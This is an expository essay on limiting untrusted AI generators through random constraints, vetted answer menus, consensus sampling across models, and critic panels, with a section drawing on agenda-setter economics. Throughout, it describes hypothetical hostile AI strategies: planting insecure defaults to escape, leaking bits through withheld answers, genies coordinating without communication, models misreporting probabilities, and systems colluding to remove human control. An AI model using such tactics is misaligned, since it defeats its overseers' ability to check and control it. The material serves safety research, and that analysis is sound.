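In Gwern's scenario, people ask an AI for a plan to cure cancer, with heavy safety constraints. They get a long list of cloud-computing steps, which they inspect dozens of times without finding anything suspicious. But no step sets a password for the databases, and within hours strangers find them and copy the AI from its backups. The AI knew that this was a common mistake, but avoiding it was not part of curing cancer. Gwern then adds one malicious choice between two options. Two database products suit the job equally well, but one has insecure default settings, and the AI always picks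 that one and gives truthful reasons for its choice.

Another commenter replied that the hashed subset leaves the generator too little freedom to choose the database. If two complete plans survive, for example, both may use the same database. The reply is correct, but the method still fails. If half of all acceptable plans use the insecure database, a single random survivor will use it 50% of the time, the same rate as an unmanipulated random draw. With two survivors, the generator can find an insecure plan 75% of the time, and with ten, 99.9% of the time.

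Fischer agreed that people should use the method only for tasks where few of the acceptable outputs involve freeing the AI. He considered Gwern's leak an ordinary security problem, which people could prevent by keeping the AI's computer off the internet and carrying out the plan on a different machine. He argued that removing deliberate sabotage would still be extremely useful, because people would then have to guard against accidents and human hackers rather than a superintelligent adversary.

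Fischer and Gwern are each right about some tasks. A backdoor that combines a compiler bug with a rare hardware fault probably occurs in very few valid programs, and Fischer gives this as a case where his method should work. A plan that links dozens of commercial software products is much closer to Gwern's description.

### Answers that the generator withholds

If no answer arrives, people will be tempted to ease the requirement, and Fischer warns that a deceptive generator could exploit this by staying silent until they do. In the example with 1,000 dangerous options, suppose people respond to each silence by drawing a new hash function and dividing *m* by ten. The chance that a dangerous option survives is at most 0.01% at first, and this upper limit rises tenfold with each reduction. After four reductions, *m* is 1,000, and on average one dangerous option survives.

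Redrawing the hash function without lowering *m* has the same flaw. Each draw has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaving a dangerous option, but a generator can answer only when a dangerous option survives, which takes about 10,000 draws on average. Nobody would redraw that many times by hand, but an automated system might. The answer it got would be dangerous, even though every draw met Fischer's bound.

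People can limit this by deciding in advance how many reductions to allow. If they allow one, from 10 million to 1 million, the total risk is at most 0.11%, and if the generator submits nothing a second time, they go without an answer. In the example, an honest and capable generator would have nothing to submit in fewer than one in 100,000 draws, so silence suggests that the generator is withholding, that it isn't capable enough, or that the estimate of |*S*| is wrong. Fischer would compare several generators to find out which explanation is right, but he notes that they might all follow the same deceptive strategy.

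One commenter pointed out that a generator can also send one bit per question by choosing whether to answer, and wondered whether someone could conquer the world with a kilobyte, or about 8,000 questions. Releasing every result after a fixed time prevents the generator from sending more information through the timing of its answers. But it could still affect the world by solving only the problems whose solutions suit it, and a random constraint doesn't prevent this.

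### Christiano's questions to the genie

In 2010, Christiano tried to remove all choice from the generator. The scheme in *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* uses a new genie for every question, and the filter reports only whether that genie found a valid proof. The first genie must find a proof of length 1, the next a proof of length 2, and so on until one succeeds. Later genies then fix the proof one digit at a time, looking for a proof of that length that begins with 0, or with 1 if that fails, and repeating this for each longer prefix. The result is the shortest proof the genies could find, and the alphabetically first of that length. The filter always replies after exactly ten minutes so the genies can't signal through timing.

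This takes about two questions per bit. Christiano also sketched a faster version that is close to Fischer's method. A binary search first finds the shortest length at which a genie can supply a proof. The scheme then adds *k* random constraints, each satisfied by half of all possible proofs, which cuts *N* valid proofs of that length to about *N*/2^*k*. A second binary search finds the *k* at which one or two remain, so the last genie has almost no choice of which proof to return. A proof a trillion bits long would take about 80 questions. This version returns a random proof of the shortest length rather than the alphabetically first one.

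Both versions fail if genies withhold answers. Christiano relied on incentives to prevent this. People free a genie that finds a proof and destroy one that doesn't, and each genie cares most about its own release. Commenters replied that the genies could coordinate without communicating, because each could predict what the others would do and withhold every proof except the first one containing a harmful message. Christiano answered that a genie gains nothing by sacrificing itself for the others, but later conceded that he couldn't prove how a rational agent would behave here. When a commenter later suggested that genies might commit to cooperating before knowing which of them would be sacrificed, he gave up the scheme in his reply.

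### Menus that people write

A simpler restriction is to let the AI choose only from a short list of answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, call this a low-bandwidth oracle. They assume that the AI is arbitrarily intelligent, wants to escape and knows at least one message that would get it released. People therefore permit only a list of answers that contains no such message. In the extreme case, the list is "yes" and "no". For more general answers, people can estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only answers shorter than that.

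The protection comes from the people who write and vet the list. If the AI wrote it, the list would be a candidate pool like any other. Suppose instead that the city's engineers write 20 pump programs and the AI recommends one. If 1 in 10,000 such programs is harmful, the chance that the list contains a harmful one is at most 0.2%, and the worst the AI can do is pick it. However, the city can't get a better program than its engineers can write.

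Some useful questions fit this format. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest choosing a research project by funding the AI's pick alongside a random one and rewarding the AI according to how much better its pick does. In *Contest* (2019), Armstrong offered $1,000 in prizes for good questions to put to such systems. *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* (2020) lists predicting crimes and criticising plans as the joint winners for low-bandwidth oracles. To criticise a plan, people list possible criticisms, examine the AI's choice and a random one, and reward the AI if its choice proves more useful.

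A series of answers can be dangerous even if each answer is safe on its own. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits to answer, when people trust only messages of up to 5 bits. People could ask two AIs for half of the answer each, but if nobody can check one half without the other, each AI can supply half of a dangerous message. People have vetted the 32 possible 5-bit messages, but not the 1,024 pairs they can form. The design therefore requires each AI to care only about the reward for its current answer, and people to settle that reward before they ask the next question.

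A short list of answers doesn't prevent every kind of steering either. A prediction can come true because people act on it, for example when investors buy a share because the AI predicted that it would rise. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions whose best answer stays the same once people know it. A commenter on the contest described a worse case, in which one of the listed actions would stop a hostile AI that is about to emerge. An oracle that expected a reward from the hostile AI would recommend a different action, and the people who vetted the list could have found every entry harmless.

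### Random tests of a copied system

*Safe Distillation With a Powerful Untrusted AI* applies random constraints to a whole function rather than a single answer. People have a trusted but slow source of answers, *g*, which might be a human expert, and an untrusted AI builds them a fast copy, *f*. The copy may be right almost everywhere but catastrophically wrong on one input, *x*\*. People can consult *g* while testing but not after deployment, when they need a procedure that flags suspicious inputs. It must flag *x*\* if the copy is wrong there, and no more than 1% of inputs if the copy is perfect and the AI honest. The theorem shows that people can run such a procedure in a reasonable amount of time if *g* belongs to a known family of functions that have short descriptions and are quick to evaluate.

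The AI hands over *f* first. People then draw random test inputs and record *g*'s answers before the AI makes any further claims, so it can't fit the copy to the tests. Only functions in the family that reproduce every recorded answer remain candidates for *g*. A function that is wrong on more than 1% of inputs passes *k* tests with probability below 0.99^*k*. If 100 bits describe each function, the family has at most 2^100 members, and about 7,600 tests leave less than a 0.1% chance that any function this inaccurate remains. This bound comes from adding the small probabilities for each function, as in the proof of Fischer's first claim.

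The AI must next prove how many candidates remain by answering questions designed to expose false claims. For each input after deployment, it must also prove that a large share of the candidates agree with *f*, and people flag the input if it can't. Nearly all candidates match *g* on nearly all inputs, so inputs are rarely flagged if *f* is a perfect copy of *g*. If *f* is wrong at *x*\*, nearly all candidates probably disagree with it there, and the AI has no valid proof. These proofs use a protocol by Goldwasser and Sipser, which also relies on random hash functions. People pick a hash function and a value, and the AI must produce a member of the set being counted that hashes to that value. This is usually possible if the set is large and usually impossible if it is small.

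The theorem assumes that *x*\* is selected at random. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, explain why this assumption matters in a closely related game. An attacker chooses a function, learns a randomly drawn trigger input, and alters the function so that its output changes on the trigger but on few other inputs. A defender receives either the original with a random input or the altered version with its trigger, and must tell which. If the attacker could choose the trigger, the two functions could swap roles, and no defender could tell which was the original.

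With unlimited computing power, the defender almost always wins if the altered share of inputs is far below 1/*d*, where *d* is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of inputs on which the family can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. The defender makes many predictions of the original's answer from small random samples and takes the majority vote. But Christiano and colleagues show that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for circuits of polynomial size, a class that covers practically every program that runs quickly.

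*Safe Distillation With a Powerful Untrusted AI* gets past this barrier by having the untrusted AI do the hard computation. In the proof, the AI counts the candidates by checking every function in the family, which is far beyond any real computer when there are 2^100 functions. It also has to supply a proof for every input after deployment. The post lists both requirements as weaknesses, along with the random choice of *x*\*. The theorem therefore doesn't cover an AI that builds a copy of the city's pump controller and chooses when the copy fails, such as during a dry week.

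## Combining several generators

Every method so far restricts a single generator. The city could instead ask three AI systems, built by different companies, to write its pump programs. It could then use dilution, putting all the programs into one pool so that a hostile system wrote only some of them. Or it could use agreement, accepting a program only if several of the systems might have written it. Dilution needs no new mechanisms, but it protects far less than agreement.

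### Diluting a shared pool

Suppose three generators each submit 100 programs, and the verifier passes 90 from the strongest generator and 5 from each of the others. A uniform random pick then selects one of the strongest generator's programs 90% of the time. If that generator is hostile and has planted the same dependence in all its programs, adding the other two generators only reduces the chance of picking a program with that dependence from 100% to 90%.

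A generator can also increase its share by submitting more programs. If the strongest generator submits 10,000 programs and 9,000 pass, the selected program is one of those 9,000 99.9% of the time. A cap on submissions prevents this, but it doesn't make the shares equal, because a more capable generator gets more of its programs past the verifier.

The city can fix this by first picking a generator at random and then picking one of its admissible programs. A program from the strongest generator is then chosen 33% of the time, however many programs it submits. Over ten decisions, though, the probability that at least one of its programs is chosen is 1 − (2/3)^10, or 98%, and one planted program may be enough to achieve the generator's goal.

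Even the 33% assumes that every generator produces an admissible program. If the two weaker generators each fail half the time on a hard task, independently of each other, the strongest wins 58% of the time, because it sometimes has only one rival or none. Duplicates have a similar effect. If a fourth company enters a system built on the same hostile model, that model wins half the time. Ranking by usefulness removes the dilution altogether, since the strongest generator can probably take all the top places.

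In the ideal case, dilution among three generators removes only log₂ 3, or 1.6, of the 13.3 bits of selection power in the earlier example. Removing another bit requires doubling the number of generators, and all the new ones have to be honest.

### Consensus sampling

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) relies on agreement between models instead. If two models independently produce exactly the same output, people have some reason to accept it even if one model is hostile, because the other would have produced it anyway. Long outputs almost never match exactly, so the method compares the probabilities that the models give to the same output. A language model gives a probability to each possible next word or part of a word. Multiplying the probabilities of the successive words or parts of words in a text gives the chance that the model would have written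 the whole text.

This comparison can reveal things that inspection can't, such as a message that a model has hidden in a picture too well for anyone to detect by examining the picture. The model that hid the message gives the picture a much higher probability than other models do.

The method takes *k* models. People choose *s*, the number of models they are willing to assume are safe, without having to know which ones. They also choose *R*, the number of attempts. Each attempt goes as follows:

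1. Pick one of the *k* models at random and draw an output from it.
2. Compute the probability that each of the *k* models gives to this output.
3. Accept the output with a probability equal to the average of the *s* smallest of these numbers, divided by the average of all *k*.
4. After a rejection, try again. After *R* rejections, return nothing, which is called abstention.

A high probability from one model isn't enough to get an output accepted, because acceptance depends on the *s* smallest probabilities. The first step draws a given output with probability equal to the average of its probabilities under all *k* models, and the third step divides by that same average. Each attempt therefore returns the output with probability equal to the average of the *s* smallest. That is never more than the average over the *s* safe models, whichever they are, and making *R* attempts multiplies the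 probability by at most *R*. Summing over all harmful outputs shows that the chance of harm is at most *R* times the average risk of the safest *s* models.

So the density ratio relative to the average of the safe models is also at most the number of attempts. As before, nobody has to define harm in advance. The bound holds even if the hostile models outnumber the safe ones and coordinate.

Kalai and colleagues also show that the method gives the same results as a procedure that draws *R* outputs from the safe models and then returns either one of them or nothing. The hostile models can affect only which of these *R* + 1 outcomes occurs, so they can pass at most log₂(*R* + 1) bits of information through each answer. With ten attempts, the limit is about 3.5 bits. The filtering generator described earlier has the same power if it sees *R* honest draws and forwards one.

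### Three models, one of them hostile

Suppose *k* is 3 and *s* is 2. Two models are honest and have identical output distributions, and each produces a harmful output 0.1% of the time. The third always produces a harmful output. Picking a model at random and using its output gives a harmful output about 33% of the time.

Suppose, for example, that there is only one harmful program, and that two honest models each give it a probability of 0.001 while a hostile model gives it a probability of 1. The two smallest probabilities average 0.001 and all three average 0.334, so consensus sampling accepts the program with probability 0.001/0.334, or about 0.3%, when it is drawn. Each attempt draws the program about a third of the time, so the probability that an attempt returns it is about 0.1%.

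A safe program has the same probability, p, under both honest models and zero under the hostile one. The two smallest of these three probabilities average p/2, and all three average 2p/3, so the rule accepts the program 75% of the time. About two thirds of attempts produce a safe program, so about 50% of attempts return one. About 0.2% of the returned programs are harmful, which is below the 1% that the general bound allows with ten attempts.

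Kalai and colleagues also tested consensus sampling on image generators, again with *k* = 3 and *s* = 2. Mixing the models produced unsafe images 33% of the time, while consensus sampling produced none on 30 prompts. This is a small test, since a method with a true failure rate of 10% would still pass all 30 prompts about 4% of the time.

The result depends on choosing *s* correctly. If two of the three models are hostile and *s* is still 2, the safest two have an average risk of about 50%, and the bound gives no useful guarantee. With *s* at 1, the bound requires only one safe model, but a hostile model can then force the method to abstain by giving zero probability to everything the safe model would write.

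### When honest models don't overlap

An attempt succeeds only to the extent that the models assign probability to the same outputs. If each attempt has probability *Z* of returning an output, the method abstains after *R* attempts with probability exactly (1 − *Z*)^*R*. In the example, *Z* is about 50%, so ten attempts all fail about 0.1% of the time.

If more than half the models are safe, hostile ones can't reduce *Z* to zero. With three models and *s* at 2, *Z* is at least half the overlap between the two safe models. Overlap is the probability mass that their output distributions share. If it is 20%, each attempt fails at most 90% of the time. More attempts make an answer more likely but loosen both guarantees. The table shows the limits when each safe model is harmful 0.1% of the time.

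| Attempts (*R*) | Abstention, at most | Chance of harm, at most | Bits leaked, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.1% | 1.0 |
| 10 | 35% | 1.0% | 3.5 |
| 22 | 10% | 2.2% | 4.5 |
| 44 | 1% | 4.4% | 5.5 |

If the two honest models never write the same program, a safe program from one has zero probability under the other and under the hostile model. Its two smallest probabilities are then both zero, so the rule always rejects it. If the harmful programs don't overlap either, the method always abstains.

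A hostile model can do slightly better by imitating the rare harmful programs that the honest models might produce, so that each has support from two models. In the example, *Z* becomes 0.1%, and ten attempts end in abstention 99% of the time. The other 1% of the time, the method returns a harmful program, which is still within the bound. The guarantee limits the chance of harm per request, not the harmful share of the answers that people receive. An automated system that repeats the request until it gets an answer effectively sets *R* to infinity, and in this case it would always end up with a harmful program. Users therefore need to treat abstention as final, just as they need to limit redraws of the hash function in Fischer's method.

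### What agreement requires

The main practical obstacle is low overlap between the models' outputs. Kalai and colleagues cite experiments by Vyas and colleagues (2023), who found little overlap between language models on long outputs, even when the models had identical training methods. Small differences in habit compound over a long output. Suppose two models each choose evenly between two names for every variable in a program, and they share only one of those names. With 20 variables, only about one in a million of each model's programs could also come from the other, even if both models always choose the same design. Kalai and colleagues point out that good models partly correct for this, because a model that reads a text in one punctuation style tends to continue in that style.

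A canonical form would help here, as it did with the hashed subset, because requiring every model to name variables in a prescribed way would remove the 20 choices. Overlap is also easier to get when the answer is short or tightly specified, such as a chemical formula or a yes-or-no decision. For longer outputs, Kalai and colleagues suggest having a small model that people trust not to hide anything write the answer, using short hints from the large models. They leave this as future work.

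They also suggest loosening the acceptance rule by a factor of 2^*L*, which sharply reduces abstention but raises the risk bound by the same factor and allows *L* more bits to leak. They argue that a hostile model that doesn't know the safe models' distributions probably can't exploit the looser rule. That may be true of two companies' secret models, but a hostile generator could study public models in advance.

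The bounds apply to each prompt separately, so risk and leakage accumulate across prompts. With a new pump program every day, a 0.2% risk per program adds up to a 52% risk over a year, and the hostile model could send about 1,260 bits in that time. The bounds also don't cover harm that arises only from several outputs together.

If all the models are unsafe in the same way, agreement gives no protection. In a talk with the same title as the paper, Kalai (2025) said that a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round a model's safety training, might have a 5% chance of working on present models. Multiplying 5% by ten attempts gives a bound of 50%, which is too high to be useful. He sees more promise against harms that an aligned model would almost never cause, such as hidden messages and planted security holes. The same applies to backdoors, which make a model misbehave on a particular prompt. An attacker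 would have to plant the same backdoor in more than *k* − *s* of the models, whereas some jailbreaks already work on many models at once. In the pump example, consensus sampling would help if honest systems rarely relied on the outside forecasting service, but it would let the service through if half of all honest programs used it.

Someone trustworthy also has to do the sampling and compute the probabilities. Suppose the hostile model in the example always submits its harmful program but reports a probability of 0.001 for it, the same as the honest models. Because all three numbers are equal, the rule accepts the program every time, and the chance of harm on the first attempt is back to 33%. The operator can prevent this by running the models and reading the probabilities directly. That isn't possible with a system that the city reaches only through a company's website, or with one that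 searches and revises privately before it submits a program.

The method also rejects a brilliant program if only one generator would have written it. Kalai and colleagues accept this because that generator might be the malicious one. They give the example of Dual_EC_DRBG, a standard random number generator that turned out to contain a backdoor.

### Reliable Consensus Sampling

Frequent abstention makes a system hard to use. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (Cui, Fu and colleagues, 2026) claims to remove abstention with a method called Reliable Consensus Sampling. The method makes the same *R* attempts, but keeps every rejected output and its acceptance probability. If all the attempts fail, it takes the *s* outputs with the highest acceptance probabilities (or all of them, if *R* is smaller than *s*). For each one, it adds up the *n* − *s* largest probabilities that the *n* models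 gave it. It then returns the output with the largest total, so it always gives an answer.

The 2025 preprint *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* built its safe models' distributions from the outputs of three Qwen models on two sets of harmful requests, and simulated the unsafe models by altering those distributions. Its main measure, the safe rate, is the share of all requests that ended with an answer from a safe model. When unsafe models were in the minority, the safe rate was 20% with consensus sampling and 83% with the new method. The safe rate counts an abstention as a failure, so it can rise just because a method abstains less often. The share of requests answered by unsafe models is what remains after subtracting the safe answers and the abstentions from 100%.

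| Setting | Method | Answer from a safe model | No answer | Answer from an unsafe model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe minority | Consensus sampling | 20.4% | 71.8% | 7.8% |
| Unsafe minority | Reliable Consensus Sampling | 82.9% | 0% | 17.1% |
| Half unsafe | Consensus sampling | 15.8% | 72.5% | 11.7% |
| Half unsafe | Reliable Consensus Sampling | 81.5% | 0% | 18.5% |
| Colluding unsafe models | Consensus sampling | 1.5% | 83.0% | 15.6% |
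| Colluding unsafe models | Reliable Consensus Sampling | 67.9% | 0% | 32.1% |

A request is about twice as likely to get an answer from an unsafe model under the new method as under consensus sampling, both with an unsafe minority and with collusion. But a smaller share of the new method's answers come from unsafe models. Under collusion, unsafe models supply 32% of its answers, compared with 92% of the few answers that consensus sampling gives. The new method is therefore better for someone who needs an answer every time, but worse for someone who can safely go without one. The experiments recorded only which model supplied each answer, not whether the answer was harmful.

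The preprint makes a stronger theoretical claim, that if unsafe models are in the minority, the chance of harm is at most *n* times the average risk of the safe models, plus a negligible amount. The proof adds the risk from the ordinary attempts to the risk from the final step. It treats the second risk as negligible because the method reaches the final step with probability (1 − *Z*)^*R*, and *Z* is greater than zero. But a positive *Z* isn't enough to make that probability negligible. If *Z* is one in a billion and *R* is 9, the method almost always reaches the final step.

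The bound can fail badly. Suppose there are three models, *s* is 2, and the two honest models never write the same program. The hostile model always submits one harmful program, which one honest model would write with a probability of one in a billion and the other never would. Every safe program then has an acceptance probability of zero, while the harmful one's is tiny but positive, so it ranks first whenever it comes up. In the final step, *n* − *s* is 1, so the outcome depends on a single model's probability. The hostile model gives its program a probability of 1, which no safe program matches as long as the honest models vary what they write.

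The method therefore returns the harmful program if any attempt draws it, which happens 70% of the time with three attempts and 97% with nine. Under the stated bound, the probability would be at most about 1.5 in a billion plus the negligible amount. Ordinary consensus sampling would abstain almost every time.

No change to the final step would make the claim true in every case. Kalai and colleagues prove that if a method never abstains, for some choice of the *s* safe models it makes some output at least 1/*Z* times as likely as they do on average. In the example, 1/*Z* is two billion. When honest models barely overlap, a method can't both answer every time and guarantee a low limit on the risk. The experiments don't contradict this, because they used particular simulated attackers rather than one designed to exploit the final step.

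*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* also offers a compromise in which the system tosses a coin after *R* failures to decide whether to abstain or go on to the final step. In the example with nine attempts, this would halve the risk to about 49%. In another addition, when people later find that an answer was unsafe, the system excludes from similar tasks whichever model gave that answer the highest probability. About 90% of the models identified this way in the experiments were unsafe. This could help against repeated, visible failures, but not against harm that nobody detects or that needs to happen only once.

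### Whether untrusted systems would collude

Consensus sampling assumes that at least *s* models are safe. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler argued that people might not need to trust any individual system. He considered a group of highly capable question-answering systems, some proposing answers and others criticising them. The usual objection is that the systems would collude to deceive people, but Drexler thinks people can readily prevent this by how they set up the group.

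Drexler's argument, reissued with new comments in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, borrows from elementary game theory. Collusion is easy for a few similar systems that communicate freely, interact repeatedly and can see what the others do, and easier still if it can succeed without everyone taking part. It is hard for many different systems that have little contact, make single decisions and know little about their situation, especially if one defector can ruin the plan. Drexler notes that engineers have ordinary reasons to prefer the second arrangement: varied proposers give better answers, varied critics catch more mistakes, and a fixed model that answers each question without remembering the last gives more stable results.

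The argument is much stronger for critics than for generators because a single defecting critic can defeat the collusion. In a shared pool of generators, partial collusion is enough. If two of three generators plant the same dependence and the city picks a generator at random, they succeed 67% of the time, whatever the third does. But if ten critics examine each program and any one of them can expose the dependence, all ten must stay silent for it to go unexposed. If each critic would speak up 30% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all stay silent is 0.7^10, or about 3%. If the ten are copies of one model and always decide alike, the chance is 70%. Researchers can measure how alike different companies' models are.

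A hostile critic that can veto programs without giving a reason people can check can reject honest programs until only planted ones remain. This gives it the same power as a generator that filters honest draws. An objection should therefore count only if it identifies a flaw that people or a verifier can confirm. This rule works for a missing pressure check, but less well for a dependence that looks like an ordinary design choice.

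Critics of Drexler's view reply that sufficiently capable systems would find a way to cooperate if cooperation served them all. Like Christiano's genies, they could do this without communicating. On this view, someone who sets incentives for systems far smarter than any human shouldn't expect to foresee every strategy.

Giving the systems conflicting goals is one option, but it doesn't rule out a deal between them. Suppose two systems each want control of the same resources, and each has a 1% chance of getting it while people remain in charge. Both would gain from removing people first and then tossing a coin for the resources, which gives each a 50% chance. Only goals that are almost exactly opposed would prevent such a deal, and nobody knows how to train goals that precisely. Either system might cheat once people are gone, but the risk of being cheated would have to be very high before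 a 1% chance looked better.

Drexler has replied that collusion is fragile under conditions that are natural to build, and that his argument doesn't assume limited intelligence. He also rejects the idea that each system is an agent with plans for the world. In his preferred design, some systems compete to propose plans, others help people choose among them, and others carry out small tasks within set budgets. A system that does one bounded task and keeps no memory may have no reason to bargain with other systems about the future.

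Much of the disagreement is about which kind of system people will build, and neither side has a proof. Drexler's conditions are most convincing for large groups of specialised systems, and least convincing for two general agents that know they are playing against each other. The conditions also don't prevent systems from harming people in the same way without planning to. For example, three models trained on the same data might all choose the same forecasting service because it is the best known, and a company that later took control of the service would benefit from all three choices.

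Using different models makes such shared failures less likely, but it also makes consensus sampling harder to use. Kalai and colleagues expect models from different groups, trained by different methods, to fail more independently. Those models are also the least likely to give similar probabilities to the same long program. The city would want systems that write ordinary pump programs in nearly the same way but share as few failures as possible.

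## Studies of people who set the options that others choose from

Many institutions divide decisions the way the city does with its pump programs. A school board writes a budget, and voters approve or reject it. Companies design a merger, and a regulator decides whether to allow it. Economists and political scientists have worked out how much power this gives the party that writes the options. A veto limits that power less than one might expect. A simple acceptance rule can limit it a great deal, but only if the proposer has to find its options and can't design them itself.

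### The setter model

In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) modelled an "agenda setter", an official such as a school superintendent who alone decides which budget goes to a vote and wants the largest one that will pass. If voters reject the budget, spending goes to a status quo level that the law fixes and the setter can't change.

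Suppose the median voter wants to spend 50, and as many voters want less as want more. The status quo is 20 and the setter wants 100. If the median voter dislikes overspending and underspending equally, 80 is as bad as 20, because both are 30 away from 50. Romer and Rosenthal count an indifferent voter as a yes, so the setter proposes 80 and wins. If indifferent voters said no, the setter would propose slightly less. If anyone could put a budget on the ballot, 50 would beat every other figure.

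The setter's power depends on what happens if the vote fails:

| Status quo | Budget that passes | Distance from what the voter wants |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 |
| 20 | 80 | 30 |
| 40 | 60 | 10 |
| 50 | 50 | 0 |

Voters can therefore get a budget much closer to the one they want by letting the setter spend some money without asking. If they must approve every dollar, the status quo is zero and they end up with 100. If the setter can spend 40 without asking, they end up with 60. Romer and Rosenthal also describe a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more expensive a replacement the department can get approved, although the right size for the new bridge does not depend on the old one's condition. For the same reason, they warned that a plan in Congress to review federal programmes from a budget of zero might strengthen the agencies it was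 meant to control.

For the pump programs, the status quo is whatever the city runs if it rejects the AI's proposal. If the city has already scrapped its old controller, it is in the same position as the voter with a status quo of zero. Keeping its engineers' program ready would let it reject anything worse. The battery controller described earlier has this protection because it can always call its trusted solver.

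### Oregon's school budgets

Oregon was a good place for economists to test the model. School districts there could spend up to a certain amount without a vote, but needed voters' approval to spend more. This limit was based on what the district had spent in 1916, increased by 6% a year, so it varied widely between districts and current officials could not influence it. In many districts, it was too low to keep the schools open.

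*If at First You Don't Succeed* (Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal, 1982) summarises the first results. Statistical models of spending fit better when they include the status quo as well as the median voter's wishes. The setter's threat was strongest where the status quo was too low to run the schools. Voters rarely let the schools close, as the model predicts, but some districts closed them for several months after failed votes.

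The officials could not reliably predict what would pass. A setter who knew exactly how people would vote would win every time with just over half the votes. Of 111 districts that voted in 1971, 69 passed a budget at the first attempt, 25 at the second, 13 at the third and 4 at the fourth. Some of the failures may have been deliberate, because a setter with several attempts can gain by starting high and coming down. But Ladha and colleagues found no sign that officials used the result of a failed vote to improve their next proposal.

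They also found that voters overlooked much of the state aid that their district received, and that this oversight led to important increases in spending. Part of the reason is that the aid would still arrive if the vote failed, so voters who overlook it think the status quo is worse than it is. In the example above, if the true status quo is 40 but voters believe it is 20, they will approve 80 instead of 60. A setter can therefore gain when voters are mistaken about the status quo, even if they all understand the proposal.

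Most of this evidence comes from the people who built the model, and Rosenthal (2012) acknowledges in *The Setter Model* that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on politics. Stevens and Mason (1996) provide some independent support from the Oregon districts that held votes between 1981 and 1986. *Political Markets, Property-Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending* reports that large districts used low status quo budgets and the implied threat of closure to get more money than the median voter wanted to spend. Romer, Rosenthal and Munley examined votes in 544 New York districts and found that large districts behaved more like budget-maximisers, while the proposals of small ones were closer to what the median voter wanted.

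Perhaps the best evidence comes from a change in Oregon's rules. From 1987 to 1990, a district that lost its vote could still spend at least as much as in the previous year. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter*, found that this "safety net" sharply limited officials' ability to use the status quo as a threat. Other things may also have changed in those years, but the model predicts this effect, and the evidence comes from a change in the rule rather than from differences between districts.

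### Choosing the order of the questions

A setter can also influence a group's choice among fixed options by deciding how the group works through them. Michael Levine and Charles Plott did this to their own flying club, which had to choose a fleet of aircraft. Their 1977 article, *Agenda Influence and its Implications*, deals with groups that narrow down many alternatives and then choose among the rest by a fixed procedure. According to their follow-up, *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), early discussions had cut hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred. Members disagreed strongly about these and were to choose one by majority vote at a single meeting. Levine and Plott wrote an agenda that steered the meeting towards the fleet they preferred.

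For example, suppose that in a club of 100 members, 40 want only small aircraft, 35 want only large ones, and 25 want a mixed fleet. The first two groups rank the mixed fleet second, and the third prefers small aircraft to large ones. The mixed fleet would beat small aircraft by 60 votes to 40 and large aircraft by 65 to 35. But an organiser who prefers small aircraft can first ask whether the fleet should be mixed or all of one kind. If members vote for whichever answer includes their favourite, 75 choose one kind, and small aircraft then beat large ones by 65 to 35.

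No order of questions gets the club to choose only large aircraft, because that option loses the last vote against either alternative. Members can also defeat the organiser if they foresee the second vote. Sixty of them would vote for the mixed fleet at the start if they knew that "one kind" would mean small aircraft. To know this, they have to know how the others will vote, and club members often don't.

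A single meeting can't show what the members would have chosen with a different agenda, so researchers ran laboratory experiments. Cohen, Levine and Plott designed one to encourage discussion, and the agenda was still a predominant factor in what groups chose. *Committee Decisions Under Alternative Procedural Rules* (Kormendi and Plott, 1980) compared ordinary majority rule with a closed rule, which restricts who can make proposals. Under both rules, the core predicted the committees' choices fairly well. The core is the set of outcomes that no group with the power to change them would want to change. In the budget example, the core under majority rule is just 50. If only the setter can propose, it covers everything from 50 to 100, because the setter won't propose a cut and the median voter won't accept an increase.

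People may not notice that someone is steering them. Plott and Merlob's *Mechanism Design with Public Goods* reports that a designer who controlled the subcommittees, their chairpersons and the voting rules could manipulate a group's decisions, and that participants thought the process was fair. So if a city council is satisfied with how it chose a pump program, that is weak evidence that nobody steered the choice.

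Repeated proposals give a setter even more power over a group. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, studied a setter who can make a new proposal after each vote, with the last approved policy as the status quo. They proved that she gets her favourite outcome whatever the starting policy, even though voters anticipate her later proposals and she can't commit to them in advance. The proof needs a condition on preferences that holds when there are many kinds of policy to choose from, such as ways to divide money.

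For example, suppose a setter and three voters each start with 25 units of money, and a proposal needs the support of two of the three voters. The setter can offer two voters 1 more each, take everything from the third and keep the difference, which leaves her with 48. If she repeats this, taking everything from a different voter each time, she has 72 after the second vote and 97 after the third. These voters are short-sighted, but the theorem also covers voters who anticipate later proposals. The method fails when the vote is on a single budget figure, because once spending is at 50 no higher figure gets a majority. It also fails against one decision-maker with consistent preferences, who would accept only real improvements. The method is a danger for a council that keeps voting on revisions to its pump program.

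### Delegated search

The most encouraging result comes from *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* (Kleinberg and Kleinberg, 2018). It concerns an agent who proposes a solution and a principal who decides whether to accept it, and their interests may be completely opposed. The agent draws *n* independent samples from a fixed distribution of possible solutions, each with one value for the principal and another for the agent. Before the search, the principal announces which solutions are eligible. The agent then proposes one sample, and the principal accepts it if it is eligible. She never sees the others, so the agent proposes the eligible sample it values most.

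Kleinberg and Kleinberg proved that the principal can always set a minimum value that gets her, on average, at least half of what she would get by choosing the best of the *n* samples herself. To set it, she needs to know how many samples the agent draws and how valuable solutions tend to be to her, but not what the agent wants.

Suppose the city gives an agent ten random draws from a distribution of pump programs whose yearly savings are spread evenly between 0 and 100. The best of the ten saves about 91 on average. If the city accepts any program and the agent always proposes the one that saves least, the city gets about 9 on average. If the city requires savings of at least 79 and the agent proposes the worst program that qualifies, the average rises to at least 71, because at least one of the ten qualifies about 91% of the time.

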